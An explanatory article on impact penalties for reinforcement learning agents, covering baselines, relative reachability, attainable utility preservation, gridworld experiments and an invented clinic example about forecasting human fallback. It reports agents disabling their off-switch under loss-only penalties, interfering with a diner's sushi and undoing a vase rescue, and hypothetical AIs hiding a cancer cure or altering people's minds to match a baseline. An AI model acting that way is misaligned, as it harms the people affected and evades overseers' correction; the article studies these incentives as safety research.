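# Predicting What People Would Do Without the AI: Other Agents in the Baselines of Impact Penalties

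## What is an impact penalty, and why must it predict people?

An impact penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an AI system's reward in proportion to how much the system changes the world. AI safety researchers developed the idea for reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The designer writes the reward function, which sets the reward for each outcome. Writing a good reward function is hard because it has to cover what the agent should leave alone as well as what it should do.

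In the standard example, a robot is rewarded for crossing a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The reward function doesn't mention vases, so the robot walks into the vase and breaks it. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who did much of the work on this problem, explained on the podcast AXRP that the broken vase is a side effect, meaning an impact on the environment that the objective did not require, since the robot could have gone around. A designer could add a rule about vases, but would then also need rules about the cat, the carpet, and so on. An impact penalty is an attempt to avoid listing these rules by penalizing the agent for changing its environment in general.

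Change has to be change from something. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the penalty into two parts that a designer can choose separately. One is the baseline, the state of the world with which the actual outcome is compared. The other is the deviation measure, the rule that turns the difference into a number. At each time step $t$ the agent then receives

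$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world, $a_t$ the agent's action, $r$ the reward for the task, $s'_{t+1}$ the baseline state, $d$ the deviation measure and $\beta$ a scale factor. The scale factor works as an exchange rate. Going around the vase costs the robot a little time, so a modest penalty makes the detour worthwhile. A robot that cooks omelettes has to break eggs, and there the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty for the eggs. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, found that a formula of this shape covers most proposals in the literature.

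To compute the penalty, the agent also needs a way to predict the baseline state. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, name three ingredients: a default world, a measure of impact and a model that predicts the effects of actions. The early papers mostly took the prediction model for granted, though it is the ingredient that has to account for other people.

### Three baselines

A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation. The simplest policy always chooses the no-op, the action of doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues write $I(s)$ for the state that follows $s$ when the agent does nothing for one step. If nothing in the world changes by itself, $I(s)$ is $s$, but in a world with clocks, weather and people, $I(s)$ can differ from $s$ because they change the state without the agent.

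The starting state baseline compares the present state with the state when the agent began, $s'_t = s_0$. It needs no prediction, but it attributes every change since then to the agent, including the movement of a clock's hands.

The initial inaction baseline compares the present with the world as it would now be if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The baseline state is $s'_t = I^t(s_0)$, which applies $I$ to the starting state once for each step that has passed. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed a similar comparison in 2017, using a world in which nobody ever turned the AI on, but later experiments mostly used a switched-on agent that repeats the no-op.

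The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action: $s'_t = I(s_{t-1})$. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced it to fix a fault in the initial inaction baseline, which is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. In the paper's example, a robot earns reward for rescuing wrongly discarded items. Without the robot, a discarded vase would be gone, so the initial inaction baseline leads to a penalty at every step after the rescue until the robot throws the vase away. With the stepwise baseline, the comparison restarts at each step, so the robot is penalized for the rescue only once.

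### Two ways to measure the distance

An obvious deviation measure is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor, a number of at most 1 that makes distant states count for less. With $\gamma_r = 1$ the formula gives simply the best achievable probability of ever arriving. A penalty of $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$ then has an awkward property. Once the agent has done one irreversible thing, the penalty is at its maximum, and a hundred broken vases cost no more than one.

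Relative reachability repairs this by looking at every state instead of only the baseline:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

The penalty is the average amount by which the agent's actions have made the states of the world harder to reach, compared with the baseline. Suppose a room holds two vases, each intact or broken, and each of the four combinations accounts for a quarter of all possible states. With $\gamma_r = 1$, breaking one vase puts half the states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both gives a penalty of 0.75.

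Attainable utility preservation, the proposal of Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_N$, which need not have anything to do with the task. For each one, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward that the agent could go on to collect under $R_i$ if it took action $a$ now and acted perfectly afterwards. The penalty for an action is

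$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

where $\varnothing$ is the no-op, and the agent's reward becomes

$$r(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{C(s)}\,\text{Penalty}(s,a)$$

with $\lambda$ in the role that $\beta$ had above and $C(s)$ a normalising term, usually the sum of the $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$. In words, the agent pays for any action that makes it much better or much worse at pursuing other goals than doing nothing would have made it. Gains count as well as losses because of the off-switch: an agent that hides from the people who want to correct it loses no abilities, and a penalty on losses alone would let it hide for free. The measure concerns only the agent's own abilities, though, so it can miss those of a subagent, a separate agent that the first one creates.

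The auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues used 30 randomly generated goals by default, and as few as five produced cautious behaviour in their small test worlds. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the formula to language-model agents, replacing the $Q_i$ with overseers' scores and using an action such as "defer" as the reference.

### Delayed effects and inaction rollouts

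The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact one step later, so the penalty is small. When the vase later falls off the end, the penalty doesn't count the fall, because by then it would happen even if the agent did nothing.

The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a simulation of the future in which the agent does nothing from a given state onward. The designer runs one rollout from the actual state and one from the baseline state, and compares the two. The vase breaks in one of them and survives in the other, so the agent pays at the moment when it puts the vase on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues do this by replacing each value $V(s)$ in the penalty with a weighted average over the whole idle future,

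$$(1-\gamma)\big[V(s) + \gamma V(I(s)) + \gamma^2 V(I(I(s))) + \dots\big]$$

with $\gamma$ a discount factor below 1. Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later moment, which is simpler and misses whatever happens after it.

The correction can be large. Turner and colleagues consider an agent that shuts down after two steps unless it disables its off-switch, and a single auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. At their discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth $1/(1-\gamma) = 250$. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the calculation assumes the agent will disable the switch on the next step. The penalty for escaping shutdown is therefore 1. If the agent instead keeps idling, it shuts down, and comparing with that outcome gives a penalty of 250.

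### The sushi and the vase

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in gridworlds, tiny simulated rooms in which an agent moves from square to square. Two of these rooms contain a conveyor belt that advances one square after each action the agent takes.

In the sushi gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square elsewhere, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. It should leave the sushi alone. The gridworld tests for interference, an agent's incentive to stop other people's ordinary activity to lower its own penalty.

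The vase gridworld has the same belt, now carrying a vase that breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 for taking the vase off the belt. In *Conveyor Belt*, the version that the software library MASA distributes today, the room is seven squares by seven, the belt is four squares long, and the agent can push the vase off with two moves toward the belt. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiment, an episode lasted 20 steps, and an agent that had saved the vase was supposed to stay put until the episode ended. This room tests for offsetting, an agent's incentive to undo its own effects to return to the baseline.

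The agents were simple learners that kept a table of value estimates. Each trained for 10,000 episodes, exploring less and less over the first 9,000 and not at all in the last 1,000. For every penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of $\beta$ between 0.1 and 300 and kept the best, then averaged over 20 random seeds. They scaled the scores so that 1 stands for the desired behaviour and 0 for the undesired one. The agents never saw this score. The results below are for relative reachability in its discounted form.

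| Baseline | Sushi gridworld | Vase gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0: agent takes the sushi away | good: agent saves the vase |
| Initial inaction | near 1: agent leaves the sushi | 0: agent saves the vase, then puts it back |
| Stepwise inaction | near 1: agent leaves the sushi | good: agent saves the vase |

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi room and 0.98 in the vase room, so two of these penalties made the agent behave worse than no penalty did.

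The first row has a zero because the dish is uneaten in the starting state. Once the person eats it, every state that contains the dish is out of reach, and the penalty treats the agent as if it had destroyed the dish itself. Taking the sushi away incurs a smaller penalty. Attainable utility gave the same result. The cruder measure $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$ did not, but only by accident, because the agent can never get back to the exact starting arrangement in this room. That penalty therefore stays at its maximum and gives the agent no reason to prefer one action over another.

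In the second row, the idle world contains a broken vase. An agent that has saved the vase is a few steps further from the broken-vase states than it would have been, so it receives a small penalty at every remaining step. Putting the vase back ends the penalty, and the agent keeps its reward of 50. This effect depends on the deviation measure as well as the baseline. With undiscounted reachability and a penalty on losses only, the agent behaved well, because it could always break the intact vase later and so had lost nothing.

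Turner and colleagues ran a comparable test with their own code, using agents that planned ahead with perfect models of five gridworlds. The starting state version blocked a pallet that was on its way to a person, and the initial inaction version put a rescued vase back on its belt. The version with the stepwise baseline, rollouts and a penalty on both gains and losses passed in all five. According to the forum post *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, the two sets of experiments agreed except for one result for the starting state baseline, which is good evidence that the incentives come from the formulas and not from bugs in the code.

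Results from a richer setting give some support. Partnership on AI's *Introducing SafeLife* describes a game on a large grid where some cells keep generating new yellow patterns. A simple penalty lowers the agent's reward for every cell that differs from its starting state. Agents with this penalty went straight to the generating cells and destroyed them before turning to their task. The benchmark results in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) also show that the penalty made agents less safe toward the yellow patterns. SafeLife has no human diner, but the agent's incentive is the same.

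### Second thoughts about the stepwise baseline

In 2019 the stepwise baseline seemed to be the best option. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues reconsidered this in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), using an example about a door. An agent must open the front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase and break it. With a stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase once, when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to close the door. The initial inaction baseline still contains an intact vase, so it gives the agent a reason to close the door.

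Closing the door is also offsetting, and anyone would want the agent to do it. Lindner and colleagues distinguish effects that are only a means to the task (an open door) from effects that are the point of it (a saved vase). They conclude that no existing baseline separates the two and that a new one is needed. Krakovna and colleagues would rather keep the initial inaction baseline and write a better task reward, one that rewards every state in which the vase is whole. Naiff and Goel add that if the agent reverses something long after the fact, it may hurt people who have made decisions in reliance on it, which neither gridworld models. The question is unresolved, and the stepwise baseline remains in use, for example in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025).

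The 2020 paper also turned interference from an example into a definition. Take away the task reward, so that the agent receives only the reward derived from its impact. Let $W_\pi(s_0)$ be the total that policy $\pi$ then collects from the starting state, and let $\pi'$ be the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. There is an interference incentive if some policy $\pi$ has

$$W_\pi(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

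An agent with no task should have nothing to gain by acting. Krakovna and colleagues proved that their method meets this condition in deterministic worlds, where it gives the same incentives as relative reachability with an initial inaction baseline. In the sushi room, agents without a baseline interfered once per episode, and agents with one never did. When a small neural network estimated the values, agents interfered 0.64 times per episode without a baseline and 0.05 times with one.

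### The forecast inside the baseline

Of the three baselines, only the starting state baseline does without $I$, and it is the one under which the agent takes people's food away. Initial inaction, stepwise inaction and inaction rollouts all use $I$, the next state of the entire world when the agent does nothing. Other people are part of that world, so computing $I$ requires forecasting what they will do while the agent does nothing. The forecast covers one step for the plain stepwise baseline, the agent's whole history for initial inaction, and an indefinite future for rollouts. Turner and colleagues intended the stepwise baseline to account for the responses of humans and other agents in the environment.

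Their experiments could not show whether it does, because nobody in them responds to anything. One of their gridworlds contains a person who paces back and forth. The sushi room, from DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, mentions a diner only in the source file's written description. The only moving pieces in the code are the agent and the object on the belt. When the dish reaches the end of the belt, the program runs the same lines as when the vase breaks, and the main difference is that the hidden score goes up by 50 instead of down.

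The agents didn't have to forecast anything, either. In the 2018 paper, a perfect simulator supplied the outcomes of doing nothing. In the 2020 paper, the agents learned those outcomes by trying the no-op, and assumed that the state would stay the same wherever they had not yet tried it. That assumption is harmless in a grid, but in an office it would mean predicting that nobody does anything when the AI stops acting.

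In an appendix, Krakovna and colleagues consider one unpredictable person, a human who walks into the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should keep out of the way when the human would knock over the vase and avoid breaking it otherwise, so an average over the two possibilities is the wrong baseline. The paper suggests fixing the simulator's random seed, the number that determines all its chance events, and comparing with what would have happened under that seed. Krakovna and colleagues say they do not see how to do this outside a simulation.

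Even this person behaves the same whether the agent works or idles, but the people around a real machine mostly do not. Suppose the agent stays at home instead of going to the shop. The person who wanted the food might walk to the shop, order a delivery, restart the agent, or eat what is in the cupboard. Each of these gives a different state $s'_t$, so the penalty for the same trip to the shop depends on which one the designer's model predicts.

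## How does a wrong prediction about people distort the measured impact?

A wrong forecast of what people would do can change the size of the penalty and also which of two actions is penalized more. The following example is invented and uses simple numbers.

A clinic has an AI that reorders a medicine. After a careful order, the clinic can serve 100 patients. After a careless one, which gets the quantity wrong, it can serve 50. If the AI does nothing, the result depends on a nurse. With probability $p$ the nurse notices the low stock and orders by hand, and 90 patients get the medicine. Otherwise the leftover stock serves 40. The simplest baseline is the average of these two idle worlds:

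$$b(p) = 90p + 40(1-p) = 40 + 50p$$

If the deviation measure is the absolute difference between the number of patients served and this baseline, the penalty is $60 - 50p$ for the careful order and $|10 - 50p|$ for the careless one. The last two columns of the table use a measure that counts only shortfalls below the baseline.

| $p$ | Baseline | Careful, absolute | Careless, absolute | Careful, losses only | Careless, losses only |
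|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 75 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 20 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Under the absolute measure, the careless order has the smaller penalty when $p < 0.7$, and the careful order does when $p > 0.7$.

Suppose the nurse is attentive, with $p = 0.8$, but the designer models a nurse who never reacts, with $p = 0$. Without the AI, the clinic would have served 80 patients on average, so a careless order means 30 fewer patients get their medicine. Under the designer's model, the measured impact of that order is 10, and the measured impact of the careful order, which really adds 20 patients, is 60.

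Whether the AI then orders carelessly depends on its reward. Suppose the designer sets a reward of 30 for any completed order, so the reward function omits the patients just as the robot's omitted the vase. With a scale factor $\beta$ of 1 and the inert nurse in the model, the careful order is worth $30 - 60 = -30$, the careless one $30 - 10 = 20$, and doing nothing 0, so the AI orders carelessly. With the attentive nurse in the model, the careful order is worth 10 and the careless one 0, so the AI orders carefully.

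Tuning $\beta$ can't correct for the wrong prediction that the nurse does nothing. The careless order scores higher than the careful one at every $\beta$ above zero, and once $\beta$ passes 3 the AI prefers to do nothing. Overman and Bayati replace the fixed scale factor with one that their method adjusts during operation, but rescaling can't change which of two penalties is larger. Rewarding the AI for each patient served would remove the problem here, though a designer who can write that reward needs a penalty much less.

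### Counting only the losses

One problem is that the absolute measure penalizes the AI for helping. Lindner and colleagues make a similar complaint. In their example, an AI running a chemical plant receives a penalty for the mass of waste it releases compared with a plant that is not running. Some possible reactions produce only harmless waste, and others produce a smaller mass that is mostly toxic. The penalty steers the AI toward the toxic reaction because it depends on the mass of the waste, not on how harmful the waste is.

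Counting only losses removes the penalty on the careful order, but it can also hide the harm done by the careless one. Relative reachability counts only losses, as does the more recent penalty in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*. In the clinic, the careful order never carries a penalty, because 100 patients is above the baseline whatever the nurse does. But the careless order also carries no penalty for any $p$ from 0 to 0.2. A designer who wrongly assumes an inert nurse ($p = 0$) therefore measures a loss of 30 patients as zero. The two orders are then worth the same to the AI, and it will choose the careless one if that takes any less effort.

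Turner and colleagues counted gains because a penalty that ignores them may not deter an agent from disabling its off switch. Krakovna and colleagues observed this problem in a gridworld. With the initial inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch when the penalty counted only decreases in reachability or attainable utility, but not when it counted differences in both directions. Krakovna and colleagues also warn that penalizing all differences can hinder changes that people want.

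Averaging the idle worlds before comparing hides a further loss. At $p = 0.2$ the mean baseline is 50, so the careless order has no penalty under either measure. Yet one time in five the nurse would have served 90 patients, and the careless order leaves 40 of them without medicine. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, avoid this by comparing outcome by outcome. They take the shortfall in each possible idle world, count it as zero if there is none, and only then average. Applied to the careless order, this gives

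$$p \cdot \max(0,\, 90-50) + (1-p)\cdot\max(0,\, 40-50) = 40p$$

which is 8 at $p = 0.2$. The same order also brings an expected benefit of $10(1-p)$, which is again 8, and the mean baseline cancels one against the other.

In their medical example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Under either treatment, 80% of patients survive. But the second kills some people who would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1, compared with 0 for the first.

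This method helps the clinic because it penalizes the careless order at every $p$ above zero. Applying the outcome-by-outcome comparison to absolute differences moves the flip from 0.7 to 0.625. Neither change helps a designer whose model has $p = 0$, because $40p$ is then also zero. Richens and colleagues assume for most of their paper that the causal model is known, but here the designer's model of the nurse is wrong.

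### Too little fallback and too much

The fallback is what people do about a task when the AI does not do it. The clinic example suggests that underestimating the fallback sets the baseline too low. Poor work by the AI then looks good compared with an outcome worse than people would have produced, and the penalty misses real harm.

If the model overestimates $p$, its baseline is too high. Suppose the nurse is on leave, so the true value of $p$ is 0, but the model uses $p = 1$. The careful order helps 60 more patients than doing nothing, but the absolute measure puts its impact at 10, so a large effect looks nearly harmless. The careless order helps 10 more patients than doing nothing, but both measures in the table penalize it as a loss of 40. If the supplier can fill only the careless order, an AI with the flat reward of 30 will place no order, and the clinic will serve 40 patients instead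 of 50.

Both rules assume that the fallback is better than leaving things alone. If a panicked nurse would have ordered the wrong drug, they reverse.

Krakovna and colleagues describe a case where the baseline is too low, although they don't frame it as a forecast about people. If an AI is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at almost any moment leads to a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car adds no penalty. But if a passenger would grab the wheel and prevent the crash, the baseline changes and the spill is penalized.

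No one has measured how large such errors are for impact penalties, but researchers have measured similar errors in forest conservation. Projects in the REDD+ scheme protect tropical forest and sell carbon credits for the deforestation they prevent. To issue the credits, someone has to predict how much forest people would have cleared without the project. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six independent evaluations of 44 early projects, which compared each project with what actually happened on similar unprotected land.

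Of the 44 projects, 36 reduced deforestation. But together the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations support, and the average ratio per project was 4.1. The main causes of the excess were unrealistic models and badly chosen comparison areas. One project in Peru based its forecast on land just outside its boundary, which was much easier to reach (an average of 13.8 hours' travel against 25.5) and had already lost more of its forest. Some people in the industry had blamed the evaluators' satellite data, arguing that it misses deforestation, but Swinfield and colleagues found that, inside the project areas, the independent data showed more deforestation than the projects had reported.

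The projects' baselines were too pessimistic about people, which is the same kind of error as assuming an inert nurse. The incentive to bias the forecast may be the opposite for an AI, though, because a project earns more when the measured difference is large, while an AI with an impact penalty does better when it is small. Still, it seems that forecasts of this kind can be wrong by a factor of several even when people have land records, years of satellite images and an official method. In the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests*, the co-author Julia Jones cautions that bad credits do not necessarily mean bad projects. Similarly, an AI's work may be good even when its measured impact is badly wrong.

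### Harm that would have happened anyway

A comparison with the baseline can also miss harm when the forecast is correct. Richens and colleagues discuss a case in which Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice had not. Bob loses his clubs either way, so comparing the outcome with what would have happened without Alice's theft gives a harm of zero. Nearly everyone would still say that Alice harmed Bob. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern give the example of Batman, who dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball would have killed him. The heart attack still harms him, even though he would have died anyway. Philosophers call this preemption, and both papers address it by considering what caused the bad outcome as well as whether it would have happened anyway.

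For impact penalties, the worrying version replaces Eve with a second AI. *low impact*, an Arbital page by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing it. Two AIs share a task, and each will take over all of it if the other stops. Each calculates that almost the same things would happen if it did nothing, so it measures its own impact as close to zero, even though together they may change the world a great deal. In the clinic, if a backup system would place the identical careless order, the penalty for that order falls to zero even though the forecast is correct.

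### Reactions missing from the idle world

The idle world includes people's reactions to the AI's idleness but can't include their reactions to its work. Anything people do because the AI succeeded is therefore a deviation from the baseline, even when the forecast of the idle world is perfect.

Yudkowsky's page describes an AI that paints cars pink. An owner is astonished to see the pink car and tells people about it. In the idle world, the car keeps its old colour and nobody is astonished. If the AI must finish the paint job while keeping the world as close as possible to the idle world, it has a reason to offset the effect on the owner's mind, for example by interfering with the owner's vision so that they don't notice the new colour. A more extreme AI could edit its programmers so that they go on doing whatever they would have done if it had stayed idle.

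The cancer cure example has the same structure. An AI that must find a cure with as few side effects as possible can find it and keep it secret, because doctors would otherwise use it to cure a great many people, which would count as a side effect. Or it could release the cure and kill enough people to keep the death rate unchanged. Counting only losses doesn't clearly help, since a cure also lowers hospitals' income.

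Suppose that after the careful order, patients tell their neighbours that the medicine is back, and 20 more people come to the clinic and are served. With the inert nurse in the model, the absolute penalty rises from 60 to 80. The AI therefore has an incentive to keep the delivery off the notice board, which would avoid the extra 20.

A stepwise baseline weakens this incentive, because once the car is painted, the owner will be surprised even if the AI does nothing more. Tricking the owner at that point would be a new deviation from the baseline. With inaction rollouts, however, the owner's surprise adds to the penalty for the painting itself, so painting the car in a way that nobody notices still leads to a smaller penalty.

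A designer might instead exempt everything that follows from completing the task. The AI would then have no reason to prevent the owner's surprise, but the exemption would also cover pink paint made of tiny machines that keep copying themselves. An AI whose penalty stops when the task is done could also prepare something large to happen just afterwards. Lindner and colleagues propose a rule based on a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The AI would have to leave alone whatever the goal state causes, and it could undo its other effects. The graph would have to include the owner. The painted car also causes the machines to copy themselves, so the AI would have no reason to stop that either.

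Yudkowsky considers separating the two by how typical they are. Most ways of painting a car pink lead people to notice, and very few lead to self-copying machines. But a typical outcome isn't always good enough, since people want a nuclear plant shut down with less radioactivity than the typical shutdown releases. The page's more modest suggestion is to have the AI list its large expected effects for the operators, who can then approve the welcome ones. For a single task, such as curing a disease, that list may be fairly short.

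### Breakfast on election day

Small things can also change what people do, which makes some forecasts about them hopeless. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly for that reason, and Alice wins. They argue that the breakfast should still count as low impact, because many minor events could have swung an election that close.

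Their remedy is to compare probabilities. Let $X$ stand for the event that the AI is turned on and $\neg X$ for the event that it is not, and let $V_w$ be a long list of coarse facts about a world $w$, such as the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of their penalty is

$$R = \max_w \big| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \big|$$

Suppose the winner of the election is one of those facts. If the AI can't tell how breakfast affects the voter, Alice's chances might be 50% with or without the AI, and the election adds nothing to the penalty. If the AI can predict the voter perfectly, her chances go from 0 without the AI to 1 with it, and the penalty reaches its maximum. The penalty for serving the same apricots therefore depends on how well the AI can predict one person.

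Yudkowsky objects that this confuses the world with the AI's knowledge of it, since it might allow an AI to release poisons as long as it doesn't know who will be hurt. Lindner and colleagues have the opposite concern, that an AI that predicts details better will find more consequences in ordinary actions and, under a strong penalty, may end up doing nothing. They don't want to weaken its predictions, because it needs them to avoid side effects.

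Not everyone accepts the verdict on the breakfast. In another version of the story, the voter would have eaten apricots anyway but would prefer biscuits, which would lead to a vote for Bob. On Armstrong and Levinstein's reasoning, the AI may serve the biscuits. The worry is that an AI allowed to decide one close call is allowed to decide a great many, and could put strong selection pressure on important features of the world. The worry is stronger if the biscuits are replaced with a marvellous breakfast that only this AI can cook. Letting that breakfast decide an election seems wrong, and if so, apricots look like the right answer in the plainer case too. Most impact penalties would lead the AI to serve the apricots.

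The disagreement seems to depend on whether the AI can foresee how its actions affect the vote. A cook who doesn't know how breakfast affects voters can't use it to choose the winner, even if breakfast decides many elections. The formula above gives a large penalty to an AI that can foresee the effect. So the doubt is a stronger objection to Armstrong and Levinstein's informal reason, that minor events could have swung the election anyway, than to their formula.

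Comparing probabilities removes one kind of noise. In a single simulation of what happens if the AI does nothing, the nurse either notices or doesn't, so the penalty for the careful order is 10 or 60 by chance. Lindner and colleagues recommended averaging out such chance events by comparing probabilities, but in 2021 they knew of no impact penalty that did this.

In the clinic example, the method still depends on the prediction about the nurse. Suppose it considers one coarse fact, whether at least 80 patients get the medicine. This is certain after the careful order, impossible after the careless one, and has probability $p$ if the AI is idle. The penalty is therefore $1 - p$ for the careful order and $p$ for the careless one, so the ranking now flips at $p = 0.5$. If the model assumes an inert nurse, $p = 0$, and the careful order gets the largest possible penalty while the careless order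 gets none.

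## What counts as the AI doing nothing, and what would people know?

In the clinic example, what happens if the AI does nothing depends on $p$, the probability that the nurse notices the low stock, and $p$ depends on what the nurse thinks the AI is doing. "The AI does nothing" can describe at least four situations, and the nurse would know something different in each.

"Doing nothing" could mean several things for a clinic's ordering AI. If nobody ever built the AI, the nurse orders by hand and checks the shelves every week. If the clinic bought it but it failed to start on the first morning, the staff see an error message and probably press the button again. If it is running but places no orders, the nurse, who stopped checking the shelves months ago, learns of the problem when the medicine runs out. If somebody switches it off in the middle of an order, the nurse sees a half-completed form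 on the screen and takes it for a finished one.

The table assigns invented probabilities to these cases. It uses the earlier absolute measure, under which the penalty is $60 - 50p$ for the careful order and $|10 - 50p|$ for the careless one.

| Why the AI does nothing | What the nurse believes | $p$ | Careful order | Careless order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody built it | ordering is my job | 0.9 | 15 | 35 |
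| It failed to start | it needs a restart | (restart) | 0 | 0 |
| It is on and silent | the AI is ordering | 0.2 | 50 | 0 |
| Somebody stopped it midway | the order has gone out | 0.1 | 55 | 5 |

Each forecast is correct for its own row, but the penalties still rank the orders differently. The penalties for the failed start are zero because the restarted AI places the same order it would have placed the first time, so the idle world and the actual world end up the same.

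A clinic with a silent AI also serves fewer patients than a clinic that never had one, 50 on average instead of 85, because the nurse relies on a machine that isn't working. A designer who uses the silent AI as the baseline treats this shortfall of 35 patients as normal.

### What the papers mean by inaction

Krakovna and colleagues assumed that the no-op has the same effect as turning the agent off for that time step. In a gridworld where nobody watches the agent, an idle agent and an absent one give the same result. Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), later told a commenter that the "doing nothing" baseline can be seen as like never deploying the agent, in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. If someone dies in the meantime, she wrote, the death is not part of the agent's impact. That seems right for a death unrelated to the agent, but it is less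 clear when a patient goes without medicine because the nurse relied on an AI that stayed silent.

Naiff and Goel also accept both versions of the AI doing nothing, one where nobody turned it on and one where it outputs an empty string. Elsewhere they describe ChatGPT's statement that it isn't designed for a certain kind of conversation as a no-op. Users would react differently to each of these. A user who gets a refusal has reason to ask somewhere else, while an empty reply looks like a fault, so the user has reason to try again. A user who never had the tool would have asked someone else from the start.

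One example in Yudkowsky's page *low impact* uses a baseline in which the AI performs the null action after being told its task. The programmers in that baseline have given an instruction and seen nothing happen, so they are probably looking for a bug. The AI in his example edits its programmers to match the baseline, so it would have to make them behave like people debugging an unresponsive machine.

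Stopping midway can be worse than never starting. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early list of research problems, gives the example of a robot that is carrying a heavy box, where suddenly ceasing to act may be far from passive. If someone is holding the other end, they have about a second to react.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, separate the world without an AI from the AI's own actions. The usual model of an environment has one table of transition probabilities for each action. They add another table, $P_\emptyset$, for the case where nobody deploys the agent. If $H^\emptyset$ is the sequence of states that follows from this table, the baseline value is

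$$V^\emptyset = \mathbb{E}\left[r^*_\gamma(H^\emptyset)\right]$$

where $r^*_\gamma$ adds up the designer's true reward over time, with later rewards discounted. They use the baseline value as the threshold between benefit and harm in a definition of catastrophe, not in an impact penalty. Nothing in their model forces a silent AI to have the same effect as no AI. People also stay active in $H^\emptyset$, and their activity may go on improving the world.

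But $P_\emptyset$ gives the next state from the current state alone, so anything people believe about why there is no AI must be part of the state. Marklund and colleagues start the comparison when the agent first becomes available and its designer decides whether to deploy it. A designer who decides against deployment knows why there is no AI and has no reason to panic. The clinic's nurse also still checks the shelves at that point. If the comparison started after a year of automatic ordering, the same $P_\emptyset$ would start from a clinic where nobody checks the shelves.

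Since the definition of inaction can change the penalty this much, whoever bears the penalty shouldn't be able to choose the definition afterwards. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which is about pricing the side effects of AI agents, handles this with a contract that fixes a safe default for every action an agent intends. The default keeps the same intent while committing the outside world to as little as possible, and the operator can't pick another one after seeing the charge. For an order of medicine, the default might be a saved draft. The contract would still have to specify whether anyone tells the nurse about the draft.

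### A signal that almost always gets through

Armstrong and Levinstein count the AI as doing nothing when people have built it but not turned it on. To make this precise, they suppose that the turn-on signal travels along a wire through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. In their penalty, $X$ means that the signal gets through and $\neg X$ means that it doesn't.

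One advantage is that the designer doesn't have to describe a world without the AI from scratch. They specify a physical event and use ordinary conditional probability to work out what would follow. Stuart Armstrong had used the idea before in *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), where one AI writes the source code of another and a random event occasionally erases the code as it is output. In a later post, *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (2015), he recommended choosing an event that the AI can't influence, such as a chaotic process or a past event whose recorded result nobody has revealed yet.

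Another advantage is that the probabilities given $\neg X$ don't depend on how likely $\neg X$ is, so the designers, who want to use their AI, can make the signal almost certain to get through.

In a footnote, Armstrong and Levinstein raise two worries about how people would respond to $\neg X$ because of this near-certainty. People are likely to question their probability estimates, and they will probably try to turn the AI on again.

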